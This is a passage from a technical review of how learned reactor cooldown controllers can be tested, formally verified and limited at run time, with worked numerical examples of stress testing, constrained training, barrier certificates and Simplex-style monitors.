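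In 10,000 tests, the team found no fault in the system's logic. They attributed one apparent failure, which they could not reproduce, to the test equipment, and some early and late trips to inaccuracy in the signal-conversion modules. By the failure-free formula, 10,000 tests without a failure put the failure probability below about 0.0003 at 95% confidence. Counting the apparent failure as real would raise this limit to about 0.0005, so the result depends partly on an engineering judgement about one test.

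This approach suits a cooldown controller because it starts from the risk model instead of from scenarios the designers chose, but it would be harder to carry out. A protection system mostly has to decide when to trip, so Chu and colleagues could calculate all the signals beforehand. A cooldown controller changes the plant with every action, so the accident code has to run alongside it. After retraining, engineers would have to repeat those calculations because the new policy would take the plant along a different path.

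### Importance sampling

Random runs mostly repeat ordinary accidents, which a good controller handles easily. Importance sampling tests dangerous conditions more often than they would occur, then corrects for this in the estimate:

1. Write down the true probability f(x) of each set of conditions x.
2. Choose another distribution g(x) that makes dangerous conditions more common without leaving out any condition in which the controller might fail.
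3. Draw n sets of conditions from g and run the controller in each.
4. Give each failed run the weight f(x)/g(x), and each successful run a weight of zero.
5. Average the weights over all n runs.

In a hypothetical example, a temperature sensor sticks in 1% of accidents and a feedwater pump independently fails in 2%. The testers instead give each fault a probability of one half, so each of the four combinations occurs in about 250 of 1,000 runs.

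| Condition | True probability | Weight of a failed run | Failures in 250 runs | Contribution to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both faults | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | 200 | 0.00016 |
| Stuck sensor only | 0.0098 | 0.0392 | 20 | 0.00078 |
| Failed pump only | 0.0198 | 0.0792 | 5 | 0.00040 |
| Neither fault | 0.9702 | 3.8808 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated failure probability is the sum of the last column, 0.0013, with a standard error of about 0.0002. Ordinary random testing would need about 22,000 runs for the same precision. The estimate also gives the designers a reason to look first at the stuck sensor alone, which contributes almost five times as much to the total as both faults together. The controller nearly always fails when both faults occur, but that happens much less often.

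However, the small standard error understates the uncertainty. A single failure with neither fault present would add 0.0039 to the estimate, roughly quadrupling it. The 250 runs without a failure in these ordinary conditions rule out only failure probabilities above about 1.2%, so at 95% confidence the true total could be almost ten times the estimate. Reducing the uncertainty from ordinary accidents to 0.001 would take about 2,900 runs without a failure. With these included, the whole programme would still need fewer than 4,000 runs.

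Mendizábal Sanz reports that importance sampling and related methods were generally more efficient than Wilks's method in numerical experiments. He notes that the confidence limits from these more efficient methods are only approximate for a finite number of runs, which may be a disadvantage in licensing.

### Adaptive stress testing

Importance sampling requires testers to know roughly which conditions are dangerous. Adaptive stress testing, first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, searches for those conditions automatically. It keeps the controller fixed and trains a second program, the adversary, to make the controller fail in the most likely way it can find.

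In a cooldown, the adversary might choose a new set of disturbances every 12 seconds, such as a sensor error, a change in leak flow or a pump failure. The simulator applies them, the controller responds, and the cycle repeats until the controller breaks a limit or the run ends. The adversary's score for the run is

score = Σ ln P(disturbances at each step) − penalty

The adversary receives no penalty if the controller fails. Otherwise it receives a large penalty that grows with the distance from failure, which testers can measure with the robustness score from signal temporal logic. The adversary is therefore penalized less for a near miss and can improve on it in the next run.

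The logarithms steer the adversary towards likely failures. For example, a pump failure with probability 1 in 1,000 and a drifting sensor with probability 1 in 100 have a combined score of −11.5. Three independent valve faults, each with probability 1 in 100, have a combined score of −13.8. If both combinations defeat the controller, the adversary will select the pump and sensor faults because their score is higher. Without the logarithms, it could score just as well by breaking everything at once, and the designers would learn very little from that.

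The search produces a specific sequence of events that engineers can replay, ideally on a second simulation code in case the failure depends on an error in the first. The controller's overall failure probability may be higher than the probability of that sequence, 1 in 100,000 in the example, because many other sequences may also cause it to fail.

### A reinforcement learning search for severe accidents

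In *Inferring Severe Accident Scenarios in Nuclear Power Plants with Reinforcement Learning (RL)* (2023), Song, Lee and colleagues at KAIST and Hanyang University used a related method to search for damaging accidents. Their program chose when each of six components, including the high-pressure injection pump and an auxiliary feedwater pump, would fail after a plant had lost the water that cools its equipment. It trained for 1,000 episodes on a fast model fitted to an accident code. The team then generated 1,000 scenarios, took the most common failure time for each component and simulated the combination in the accident code MAAP.

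The team tried two rewards. One favoured an early rise in primary pressure, because pressure peaks when the reactor vessel fails. The other favoured an early rise in core exit temperature to the level at which operators switch to severe accident guidelines.

| Result in MAAP | Pressure reward | Temperature reward |
|---|---|---|
| High-pressure injection fails | 15 hours | 1 hour |
| Core starts to uncover | 22.2 hours | 8.1 hours |
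| Severe accident guidelines begin | 23.9 hours | 9.1 hours |
| Fuel cladding that reacts | 0.04% | 39.27% |
| Reactor vessel fails | No | No |

The choice of reward strongly affected which accident the search found. The vessel survived in both cases because the simulation included the operators' emergency measures. When the team disabled those measures, the scenario found with the pressure reward ended in vessel failure. A search with a poorly chosen reward could therefore make a plant or controller look safer than it is.

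Checking the final scenarios in MAAP was sensible, since the fast model simplified the accident. But taking the most common time for each component separately may have produced a combination that appeared in none of the program's scenarios. With the temperature reward, the most common time for high-pressure injection appeared in 888 of 1,000 scenarios, but the most common times for the other components each appeared in only 101 to 335. If the times were independent, the combination would appear less than once in 10,000 scenarios. Song and colleagues report no comparison with 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios, so it is unclear how much the learning helped.

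The reward did not include the probability of each failure, so the search favoured severe accidents over likely ones. The search also tested a plant and its emergency measures without a learned controller. Applying the method to a cooldown controller would require adding the controller to the simulation, rewarding violations of its safety requirements and penalising unlikely faults.

### When a search finds nothing

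If an adversary makes 10,000 attempts to make the controller fail and none succeeds, testers cannot use 10,000 as the number of tests in the failure-free formula. The adversary chooses each attempt based on earlier ones, so the attempts are neither independent nor drawn from the operational profile. Most may have involved large leaks with failed pumps, and none may have covered a narrow range of break sizes in which the controller fails without any other fault.

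Testers can measure how well the search works by planting faults. They might alter copies of the controller so that each fails in a known situation, then count how many of these failures the adversary finds. Finding nine out of ten would be encouraging, but real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, and the result would not show how likely the controller is to fail.

The search for failures is most useful before the final random tests, because retraining the controller after they begin means starting the count again. A failure found later does not always justify retraining. If its conditions occur in one accident in 10,000, it adds at most 0.0001 to the failure probability. With a target of 0.01, the designers might reasonably record the weakness and keep the controller they have tested.

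## What can be guaranteed before the controller is used

Testing cannot cover every condition, so engineers would like a guarantee that holds for every condition in a stated range before they connect the controller to a plant. Researchers use "guarantee" for three things. Some train a policy under a constraint, which discourages violations but proves nothing about the finished policy. Others prove a property of the finished network alone, for example that it never commands a valve to move by more than 5 percentage points at once. Still others prove a property of the network and the plant together. A cooldown needs this third kind too, because the network outputs valve positions, and proving that the coolant will cool slowly enough requires a model of how the plant responds to them.

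### Constraints imposed in training

Designers who want an ordinary learned controller to respect a limit have to add a penalty to the reward and guess its size. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the limit separate. It seeks the highest expected reward R among policies whose expected cost C stays below a chosen limit d. The cost might be the fraction of time that the plant cools too fast. Training then maximises

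R − λ(C − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ sets how heavily violations are penalized. Designers choose the limit d, which has a physical meaning, and training finds λ by raising it while the policy exceeds d.

Sun and colleagues used this method for routine operation of a simulated 320 MW salt-cooled reactor. Ordinary PID controllers adjusted the reactor power and the pumps, while the learned policy set the power target. The policy had to follow demand, including cuts of up to half the plant's power, and keep two heat exchanger temperatures within limits that reduce wear. After 21,600 training episodes, the team tested the policy on 30 new episodes and compared it with policies trained with fixed penalties for breaking the limits.

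| Price on violations | Share of time in violation |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | 37.0% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 9.2% |
| Fixed at 0.3 | 0.39% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 0.33% |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.49% |
| Learned | 0.15% |

Learning the penalty weight avoids the bad results seen with fixed weights of 0.1 and 0.2, without manual tuning. The advantage over the best fixed weight is small, and the published results do not include the spread between training runs. Learning the weight also did not ensure compliance by itself, since a policy whose network had memory still broke a limit 8% of the time.

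The team originally wanted to limit the chance that a run ever breaks a limit. That chance is hard to optimise directly, so they limited the expected number of time steps in violation, which can only be larger:

P(at least one violation) ≤ E(number of steps in violation)

If the expected number of violations per run were 0.01, at most one run in 100 would contain a violation. But 0.15% of a 2,250-step run is about 3.4 steps, and the inequality gives no assurance when the expected number is above 1, because a probability can never exceed 1. The violations could have occurred in all 30 tests or in just one. Sun and colleagues classify their method as "constraint satisfaction encouraged", which is a fair description.

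They then trained a policy with a finer time step and ran it on the full SAM code, restricting how quickly it could change its power request. The policy followed demand until one temperature approached its limit, when its requests began to oscillate and disturbed the rest of the plant. They suspect that the reduced-order model used in training did not capture how sharply reactor power responds to sudden changes.

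### What an average limit permits

Suppose designers train a cooldown controller to exceed the cooling-rate limit for at most 1% of the time on average. One policy exceeds it for about a minute in every 98-minute cooldown. Another never exceeds it in 99 accidents out of 100 but cools too fast throughout the hundredth, perhaps the one with the largest leak. Both meet the constraint exactly, so training does not increase the penalty for exceeding the limit in either case.

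Limiting the share of accidents with any violation to 1% would reject the policy with the brief excursions and accept the one that fails completely in a rare accident. Designers could instead limit the average share of time in violation over the worst 1% of accidents, which is 1% for the first policy and 100% for the second. They would still have to estimate that average from a few examples during training, because an accident with a probability of 1 in 100 occurs only about eight times in 800 episodes.

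### Bounding the network's output

Network verification calculates bounds on a network's outputs over a whole set of inputs. Take a toy controller with two hidden units that reads the cooling rate r, in °C per hour, and adjusts the dump valve:

h₁ = max(0, r − 50)

h₂ = max(0, 50 − r)

u = 0.5h₂ − 0.5h₁

Here u is the change in valve opening, in percentage points. If r is between 48 and 54, h₁ is between 0 and 4 and h₂ is between 0 and 2, so u is between −2 and +1. This proves that the valve moves by less than 5 percentage points for every cooling rate in the range, including untested ones.

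This simple arithmetic gives loose bounds in larger networks because it treats the hidden units as independent. Verification tools use tighter formulas and, where these are not enough, split the input range and bound each piece separately. Each run ends with a proof, a counterexample, or a timeout.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems with networks of up to 138 million parameters. In one long-standing set, each network has five inputs and about 13,000 parameters and advises an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first posed these problems, some took days or never finished, and the competition now allows 116 seconds for each.

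Lee's emergency policy has less than half as many parameters. Twelve of its 17 inputs describe equipment. If each of these is either on or off, there are 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, each leaving a problem with five continuous inputs. At 116 seconds per combination, one computer would process them all in at most five and a half days, though it might leave some undecided. Seoung and Lee's controller is even easier to check because its only inputs are the average cooling rate and the target. With a fixed target, an engineer could plot the whole policy as a single curve.

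The verifiers are programs and may contain mistakes. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and some of its problems contain hidden counterexamples to expose tools that produce false proofs. One team spent two months building the tool that came second, mostly with an AI coding assistant. Rounding is another difficulty, because many tools assume exact arithmetic, while real computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues warn that such numerical details can change a result that is very close to a limit. Engineers can allow for this by proving that the controller meets a slightly stricter limit than the plant needs.

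### Following every possible state forward

Closed-loop reachability analysis covers the plant as well as the controller. Starting from a set of possible states, a tool bounds the controller's actions, uses the plant's equations to bound every state that could follow, and repeats. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) defines the result as the set of states that a system can enter after some bounded time.

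Suppose that opening the valve by one percentage point raises the toy plant's cooling rate by 1 °C per hour. The next cooling rate is then

r′ = r + u + w

where w covers everything the model leaves out and can take any value from −1 to +1. The table shows two ways to calculate the possible cooling rates.

| | Using u = −0.5(r − 50) | Treating r and u as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 48 to 54 | 48 to 54 |
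| After one step | 48 to 53 | 45 to 56 |
| After two steps | 48 to 52.5 | 41 to 59.5 |

Both columns include every rate that can occur, but only the middle column proves that the rate stays below 55. The right-hand calculation combines the highest cooling rate with a valve movement that the controller would make only at the lowest rate. These impossible combinations widen the range for the next step. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early closed-loop methods often had large errors of this kind. Current tools reduce them by tracking how actions depend on states and by splitting the starting set.

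### Barrier certificates

In the middle column, every possible rate after one step is still inside the starting range. The same must then be true after every later step, so this calculation covers a cooldown of any length.

A barrier certificate extends this idea to more complicated systems. It is a function B of the plant state x that separates the states the plant can reach from the unsafe ones. If the plant changes at a rate f(x, π(x)) under policy π, B must meet three conditions:

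B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state

B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state

∇B(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0

The left side of the last condition is the rate at which B changes. To reach an unsafe state, B would have to rise through zero, but it is always falling at zero. For a controller that acts in steps, the last condition instead requires that if B is at or below zero now, it will be at or below zero after the next step. In the toy example, B(r) = r − 54 works because a rate of at most 54 leads to a rate of at most 53.

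Finding a barrier certificate B is hard, and failing to find one does not show that the controller is unsafe. *Barrier Certified Safety Learning Control* (Huang, Li and Han, 2022) combines reinforcement learning with a search based on sums of squares. A sum of squares is never negative, so a computer can prove that a polynomial is never negative by writing it in that form, without checking individual states. The paper demonstrates the method on an inverted pendulum, which is far simpler than a leaking reactor.

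Another approach is to train a neural network as the certificate and check it with a network verifier. The problems of this kind in the 2026 competition have only two to six inputs. A related set of problems replaces the equations of a small drone with a network trained to imitate them, which makes verification easier. The proof then applies to the network, so a guarantee for the real drone also needs a bound on how far the drone can differ from it.

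### What current tools can prove

In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) applied four programs (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) to 12 closed-loop problems. The table shows six of these problems.

| Task | State variables | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | CORA proved it in 412 s and CROWN-Reach in 135 s |
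| Robot avoids an obstacle, trained on sets of states | 4 | 6 s | All four tools proved it in 2 to 33 s |
| Drone holds its height | 12 | 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
| Cart steadied by a rotating weight | 4 | 20 s | Three tools proved it in 3 to 66 s |
| Cart balances a pole | 4 | 10 s | CORA proved it after cutting the starting ranges to 40% |
| Spacecraft docks | 4 | 40 s | No tool proved it for the full starting range |

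The robot's controllers, like Lee's policy, have two hidden layers of 64 units. Training on sets of states instead of single points made CORA's proof about 180 times faster, so designers who want a proof should plan for it before training.

The tools also found real faults. Three of them produced examples of a double-pendulum controller labelled "more robust" breaking its limits. In the single-pendulum task, the result depended on how the tool modelled the controller's timing. Three tools proved that the controller met its requirement when it acted every 0.05 seconds, but immrax modelled it as acting continuously and found a violation. A proof for a cooldown controller would therefore need to use the plant computer's actual timing.

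### Why the plant is harder than the network

A 98-minute cooldown is about 150 times as long as the docking task. A policy that acts every second makes 5,880 decisions in that time, compared with 500 in the pole-balancing task, and the bounds can widen at each decision.

The plant also has far more state variables than the models in the competition, the largest of which have 12. An accident code that solves six equations in each of 200 volumes tracks 1,200. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces for its drone proof, and halving the ranges of just 20 uncertain plant quantities would give about a million. The state must also include earlier temperatures to check how far the temperature has fallen over the past hour, or to calculate Seoung and Lee's 30-minute average, which spans 150 decisions.

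According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), verification researchers typically represent the plant as differential equations or hybrid automata. A hybrid automaton has several modes, each with its own equations, and rules for switching between them. A long-standing nuclear example, described in *Synthesizing Switching Controllers for Hybrid Systems by Continuous Invariant Generation* (2013), consists of a core temperature and one cooling rod that moves in and out.

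In a real cooldown, pumps start and stop, tanks begin to inject, and the flow changes as steam replaces water. Accident codes use different formulas for different flow patterns, and much of this logic is in program code that reachability tools cannot process directly. The tools also have to handle uncertainty about when each switch happens. If the passive tanks inject below 4.4 MPa and the possible pressures range from 4.2 to 4.6 MPa, the tool has to follow the plant both with and without injection. Ten such uncertain switches could produce 1,024 branches, and merging them reduces computation but loosens the bounds.

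The plant model is therefore the main difficulty for a policy as small as Lee's, though not the only one. The tools could not complete the proof for the docking spacecraft, even though it has only four simple equations of motion. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its nonlinear safety requirement, and suggest that pole-balancing is hard to verify because of its frequent control steps.

A more practical approach would be to model only a few quantities, such as temperature, pressure and water levels, and include an allowance for everything the model omits, as w does in the toy example. Feedback could keep the bounds from growing, even over a long cooldown. None of the cooldown studies described earlier includes such a proof. The allowance would have to cover both the difference between the simple model and the accident code and the code's own error, which might make it too large for the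 proof to succeed.

### What a proof would establish

A closed-loop proof would show that the modelled plant meets the written requirement from every listed starting state and under every disturbance within the stated bounds. It needs no estimate of how often each accident occurs, which is an advantage over random testing. Engineers have to repeat the proof after retraining the controller, but they can run the same calculation on the new weights.

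The toy controller shows how much depends on the bounds. If the omitted effects can reach w and the reading of the cooling rate can be wrong by v, both in °C per hour, the highest rate the plant can settle at is

r = 50 + 2w + v

With w = 1 and a perfect reading, this is 52 °C per hour. If the real disturbances reach 3, it rises to 56, and the plant exceeds the limit of 55 even though the calculation is correct. With w = 1, a reading error of 3 °C per hour leaves no margin, and the drifting thermometer described earlier, with its error of 5 °C per hour, would allow a rate of 57.

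Bounding w requires validating the plant model. As with testing, any doubt about that model limits how low a failure probability the proof can support.

A verification tool could also prove that an unsafe controller meets its specification if the specification has one of the loopholes described earlier, such as allowing the controller never to start the cooldown.

Proofs about the network alone are a sensible first step because they need no plant model. For a policy the size of Lee's, engineers could try to prove that it never stops the injection pump when the temperature and pressure readings show boiling. A successful proof would rule out this dangerous action whatever the other inputs, provided those two readings were correct.

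## Limiting the controller while it runs

Tests and proofs both rest on assumptions that may not hold in an accident. Engineers can therefore put a simpler program, called a run-time monitor, between the learned controller and the plant. The monitor checks each command and overrules dangerous ones, but it does not make the network itself more reliable. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the aim is to let the learned controller act only while the conditions that support its behaviour still hold.

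### The Simplex design

The usual arrangement, called Simplex, switches between a high-performance controller and a simpler, highly reliable one. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha.

Sorting a list shows why this can work. Nobody has to prove a fast, complicated sorting program correct, because a few lines of code can check that its output is complete and in order. If it isn't, a slow program that engineers have proved correct sorts the list again. A plant is less forgiving, because nobody can take back a bad valve movement. The monitor has to check each command before it takes effect:

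1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state of the plant after that action.
3. If the fallback controller could still succeed from that state, the monitor passes the action on.
4. If not, the fallback controller takes over.

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper, Foo stresses that reliability comes from a simple, dependable core, not from how different the two controllers are.

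In the traditional design, the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lets the learned controller resume when it is safe to do so, and retrains it while the system runs. Resuming makes sense in a two-hour cooldown, because one noisy reading should not exclude the learned controller for the rest of it. But the controller should not be retrained during an accident, because the tests of its old weights would not cover the new ones.

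### What shields and barrier filters change

Simplex replaces the whole controller. Other methods intervene in single commands, or in the targets that a learned controller sends to conventional ones.

| Method | What happens to a dangerous command |
|---|---|
| Simplex | The fallback controller replaces the learned one |
| Shield | The shield rejects the action or substitutes a permitted one |
| Barrier filter | The filter makes the smallest change that satisfies a safety condition |
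| Reference governor | The governor adjusts a target before conventional controllers act on it |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits shielding to Alshiekh and colleagues (2018). For on-off actions, a shield can remove the forbidden choices. With Lee's policy, it could block the command to stop the injection pump whenever the temperature and pressure readings show boiling, and leave the other four outputs unchanged.

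Some shields allow a small risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the risk of every action in every state of a small simulated world and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, a few violations still occurred. Small risks add up over a long cooldown. If a controller made one decision every 12 seconds for 98 minutes, and each of those 490 decisions carried an independent 0.001 risk of a violation, the chance of at least one violation would be about 39%.

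A barrier filter works with a margin h, here 55.6 minus the cooling rate in °C per hour. It limits how much of that margin one step may use up:

next h ≥ (1 − s) · h

*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes s as a tuning parameter between 0 and 1. At s = 1, the filter acts only if the next step would cross the limit, and smaller values make it act earlier.

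In the toy plant from the previous section, opening the valve by one percentage point raises the cooling rate by 1 °C per hour, and effects outside the model can add another 1 °C per hour. The filter therefore limits the opening to s·h − 1 points. Suppose the plant is cooling at 45.6 °C per hour, so h is 10, and the policy outputs a command to open the valve by 3 points. With s = 1 the command passes unchanged, and with s = 0.2 the filter cuts it to 1 point.

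With s = 0.1, the filter allows no opening. The cooling rate can then settle at 45.6 °C per hour, and the cooldown from 260 °C to 170 °C takes 118 minutes, eight more than the earlier requirement permits. This delay can occur even when the filter works as designed. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies this kind of side effect, in which a filtered system settles at an unwanted point, cycles endlessly or drifts without bound.

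### Working out a switching threshold

A monitor has to act before the plant reaches the limit, because the valve takes time to respond. If the cooling rate can rise by a per minute and the response takes τ minutes, the threshold for a limit L is

L − a·τ

If the rate rises by 2 °C per hour each minute and the response time is 1.5 minutes, the rate can climb another 3 °C per hour before the valve takes effect. The monitor must therefore act at 52.6 °C per hour to keep the rate within a limit of 55.6 °C per hour.

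Other delays and errors lower the threshold further. A monitor that checks every 12 seconds could be 12 seconds late, which lowers it by another 0.4 °C per hour. Allowing for the sensor noise estimated earlier, 1.4 °C per hour for a rate calculated over 30 minutes, would bring the threshold down to 50.8 °C per hour. The 1.4 figure is only a typical error, and a cautious designer would allow for a larger one.

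Averaging causes a bigger problem because the average lags behind the actual cooling rate. Seoung and Lee's controller reads a 30-minute average. If the plant has been cooling steadily at 50 °C per hour and the rate then rises by 2 °C per hour every minute, it passes 55.6 °C per hour after 2.8 minutes, when the average is only 50.3. By the time the average reaches 52.6, the actual rate is about 68. A monitor that reads this average can limit the total temperature drop over an hour, but it can't prevent a short, severe burst of cooling.

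The threshold also limits which cooldown rates the learned controller can target. The most accurate controller in the 2025 cooldown study had a typical error of about 2 °C per hour. If it targeted 50 °C per hour and its errors followed a bell curve, it would exceed 52.6 about a tenth of the time, and the monitor would keep interrupting it. Targeting 47 would reduce this to about 0.3% of the time, but the cooldown would take 115 minutes and miss the deadline.

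### No neutral action

Many monitors can fall back on an action that is nearly always safe. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), a shield decides whether a train may accelerate, and otherwise the train brakes. A reactor cooldown has no such action. Closing the dump valves protects the vessel from rapid cooling, but coolant keeps escaping and less time remains to save the core. Leaving the valves where they are lets the cooling rate drift, and handing control to the crew takes up some of their time. Montana and colleagues faced a similar problem with their submarine reactor, where shutdown is not a neutral action either.

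A monitor that checks only one step ahead will miss a danger that takes many steps to develop. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) simulates each action one step forward and rejects it if a power line would be overloaded. In a reactor cooldown, a similar check, run every 12 seconds, would keep allowing the controller to close the valves until the core was close to damage.

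The fallback should therefore keep cooling the plant. It could be, for example, a conventional controller that holds the cooling rate at 50 °C per hour. When the monitor rejects a command, the valve should move to the position this controller calculates rather than close.

### States from which the fallback can still succeed

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines the recoverable set of a fallback controller as all the plant states from which the fallback would keep the plant within every limit and bring it, within a fixed time, to a safe end state that the fallback can maintain. For the cooldown, the end state might be a covered core with low-pressure injection running.

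The set shrinks as the accident proceeds. Take a plant that must reach 170 °C within 140 minutes of the trip, with a fallback that cools at 50 °C per hour. After t minutes, the highest temperature from which the fallback can still meet the deadline is

T = 170 + (140 − t) · 50/60

| Minutes after the trip | Highest recoverable temperature |
|---|---|
| 30 | 262 °C |
| 60 | 237 °C |
| 90 | 212 °C |
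| 120 | 187 °C |

A plant at 260 °C after 30 minutes can stay in the set only if its valves are closed for no more than two minutes in total, so a monitor that closed them for 30 seconds at each false alarm could raise at most four false alarms. A fallback that cooled at 55 °C per hour would increase this margin to almost 12 minutes, but it would exceed the monitor's own threshold of 52.6 °C per hour.

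Temperature is only one dimension of the set. The fallback also needs water in the steam generators, so losing a feedwater pump can make a state unrecoverable at once, even if the temperature hasn't changed. The deadline depends on the size of the leak, which the monitor cannot measure. In the APR1400 simulations described earlier, a 1-inch break took more than four times as long to damage the core as a 2-inch break. A monitor that always assumed the larger leak would often classify the plant as unrecoverable when the crew still had hours to act.

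Some accidents may start outside the set. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) ends or resets a training run when this happens, but operators cannot end or reset a real accident this way. Designers therefore need a written rule for these cases, such as the priority described earlier, under which operators stop following the cooling-rate limit once the core exit temperature passes 650 °C.

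Model predictive shielding uses the recoverable set in operation. A monitor simulates the learned controller acting for one more interval and the fallback then taking over. If this plan succeeds, the learned controller may act. If it fails, the monitor starts the fallback, which the previous check showed to work. A variant called gatekeeper looks for the longest time the learned controller could run before the fallback would have to start. Kim, Menon and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the learned controller act in every state where model predictive shielding does, and possibly in more.

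*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that such checks can replace an advance proof that the fallback is safe. This would help with a cooldown, where the fallback is nearly as hard to prove safe as the learned controller. However, a monitor that checks a 98-minute plan every 12 seconds needs a model that runs at 490 times real time. A simulator that runs at ten times real time would take about ten minutes for each check, so the monitor would have to use a much simpler plant model and allow for its errors.

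### Recognising unfamiliar readings

A monitor can also take over because the readings look unlike those in training, even if it predicts no violation. Checking each reading separately is not enough, because an ordinary temperature and an ordinary pressure may never occur together. A common remedy is a distance that takes the link between them into account:

d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the distances of each reading from its training average, in standard deviations, and ρ is their correlation. If ρ is 0.95 and both readings are 1.5 standard deviations above average, d² is about 2.3. If one is 1.5 above and the other 1.5 below, d² is 90, although neither reading is unusual alone.

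The designers must then choose a threshold. *Assured autonomy* (2025) describes this as a trade-off among missed detections, false alarms, delays and the workload of the people who review alarms. If the training readings follow a bell curve, a threshold of 9.2 gives false alarms on 1% of ordinary readings. With a controller that acts every second, that would mean about 59 false alarms in a 98-minute cooldown. To keep the chance of any false alarm during the cooldown to 1%, the designers would have to raise the threshold to about 26.6. The monitor would then miss a pair of readings that are each 0.75 standard deviations from average in opposite directions, for which d² is 22.5.

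Requiring several unusual readings in a row would reduce false alarms but add a short delay. The reduction would be smaller than if the readings were independent, because successive plant readings are similar and one unusual reading is often followed by another.

No threshold can catch a dangerous state that resembles the training data. A stuck temperature sensor may keep showing a normal temperature, and two different accidents can produce the same readings. The opposite error is also likely. If the simulator gets some of the physics wrong, the real plant may differ from the training data throughout the accident, and the fallback would then be in control the whole time.

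### Faults that the monitor shares with the controller

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a safety filter can fail together with the controller if both use the same corrupted data. The drifting thermometer described earlier, which makes the cooling rate look 5 °C per hour too low, would affect the monitor too. A monitor set to act at 52.6 °C per hour would not act until the true rate reached 57.6 °C per hour, which is above the limit.

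Adding sensors helps only if they fail independently. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), written for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives the example of five sensors that are each right 90% of the time. If they fail independently, a majority vote among them is right 99.1% of the time. But if heat and steam disable all five in 2% of accidents, the share of wrong results rises from 0.9% to 2.8%, mostly because of that shared cause. The report therefore asks for evidence that no such cause exists.

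A monitor for the cooldown could instead check the coolant temperature against steam pressure. The water in the steam generators is boiling, so its pressure gives its temperature. Cooling it from 260 °C to 210 °C lowers the steam pressure from about 4.7 to 1.9 MPa. If the thermometer got stuck at one reading, the falling pressure would show that the plant was still cooling. Even this check would not protect against a stuck dump valve, because the learned controller and the fallback both depend on that valve.

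The controller and the system that limits it can also share a mistaken model of the plant. *GURU* (2026), a proposed design for reactor control, addresses this by having a learned program suggest actions and checking them against a separate, validated physics model before allowing them. When the plant leaves its safe range, a conventional system takes over and alerts a human supervisor.

### Results on reactors and other systems

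Published reactor results come from routine operation, mostly in simulation. Park's *PINN-Based Digital Twin and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous SMR Load-Following Control* comb ​ines a learned controller with a PID controller and a barrier filter in a simulated 160 MW small reactor. The filter changed under 2% of commands in steady operation and about 15% in rapid transients, and each calculation took less than a millisecond. The combined system reduced accumulated tracking error by about 75% compared with PID alone.

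Park reports no safety violations, but gives results for only one of the filter's three limits. That limit is a minimum of 1.3 for a ratio that measures how close the fuel is to losing effective cooling. The lowest ratio was 2.15 with the combined system and 2.58 with the ordinary PID controller. Neither came near the limit, so the test provides little evidence of whether the filter would enforce it.

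The controller probably broke another of the limits, which allows power to change by no more than 5% per minute. After sudden 20% changes in demand, the gap between power and demand peaked at 40.4%. At the permitted rate, closing that gap would take eight minutes, and the root-mean-square error over the 3,000-second run would be at least 9%. Park reports 1.54%. Either the power moved much faster than the filter should have allowed or the figures are inconsistent. The filter also relied on a neural network's predictions of the plant's behavior, which is a weak basis for the "mathematically guaranteed" safety that Park claims.

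The salt-cooled reactor study, *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors*, gives a clearer example of a monitor failing because its model was inaccurate. A learned program chose power targets, and a reference governor used a fast model to check them against limits on temperature and pump flow. When the team ran one of the approved targets on the more detailed SAM code, the simulated plant exceeded a temperature limit. The fast model was inaccurate during changes in power, when a governor matters most. The earlier governor in *Design of a Supervisory Control System for Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors* (2022) lets operators override it, which could help if they notice such an error.

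The PUR-1 trial by Idaho National Laboratory and its partners used a real reactor, but it involved only small corrections in steady operation, so it hardly tested a takeover.

Aircraft offer a harder test of switching. In simulations by Mehmood and colleagues, neural networks steered groups of F-16s and occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the run-time checks prevented collisions. A reactor monitor would be at a disadvantage because the size of a leak is much harder to measure than an aircraft's position and speed.

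*Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) describes a power grid system that checks whether each command from the learned controller would overload any lines, then simulates the command's effect on grid frequency. If a command fails either check, an ordinary PID controller acts instead. The paper says this limits the worst case to current industry performance. That holds only if the checks catch the bad commands and the PID controller takes over a grid in no worse condition than if it had been running all along.

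### Whether the learned controller is still needed

If a perfect monitor lets the learned controller act only in states from which the fallback always succeeds, the fallback could have handled the whole accident alone. The learned controller then cannot save a plant that the fallback would have lost, unless it builds up a reserve against a later fault. For instance, a plant that has cooled further than it would have under the fallback might survive the loss of a pump an hour into the accident.

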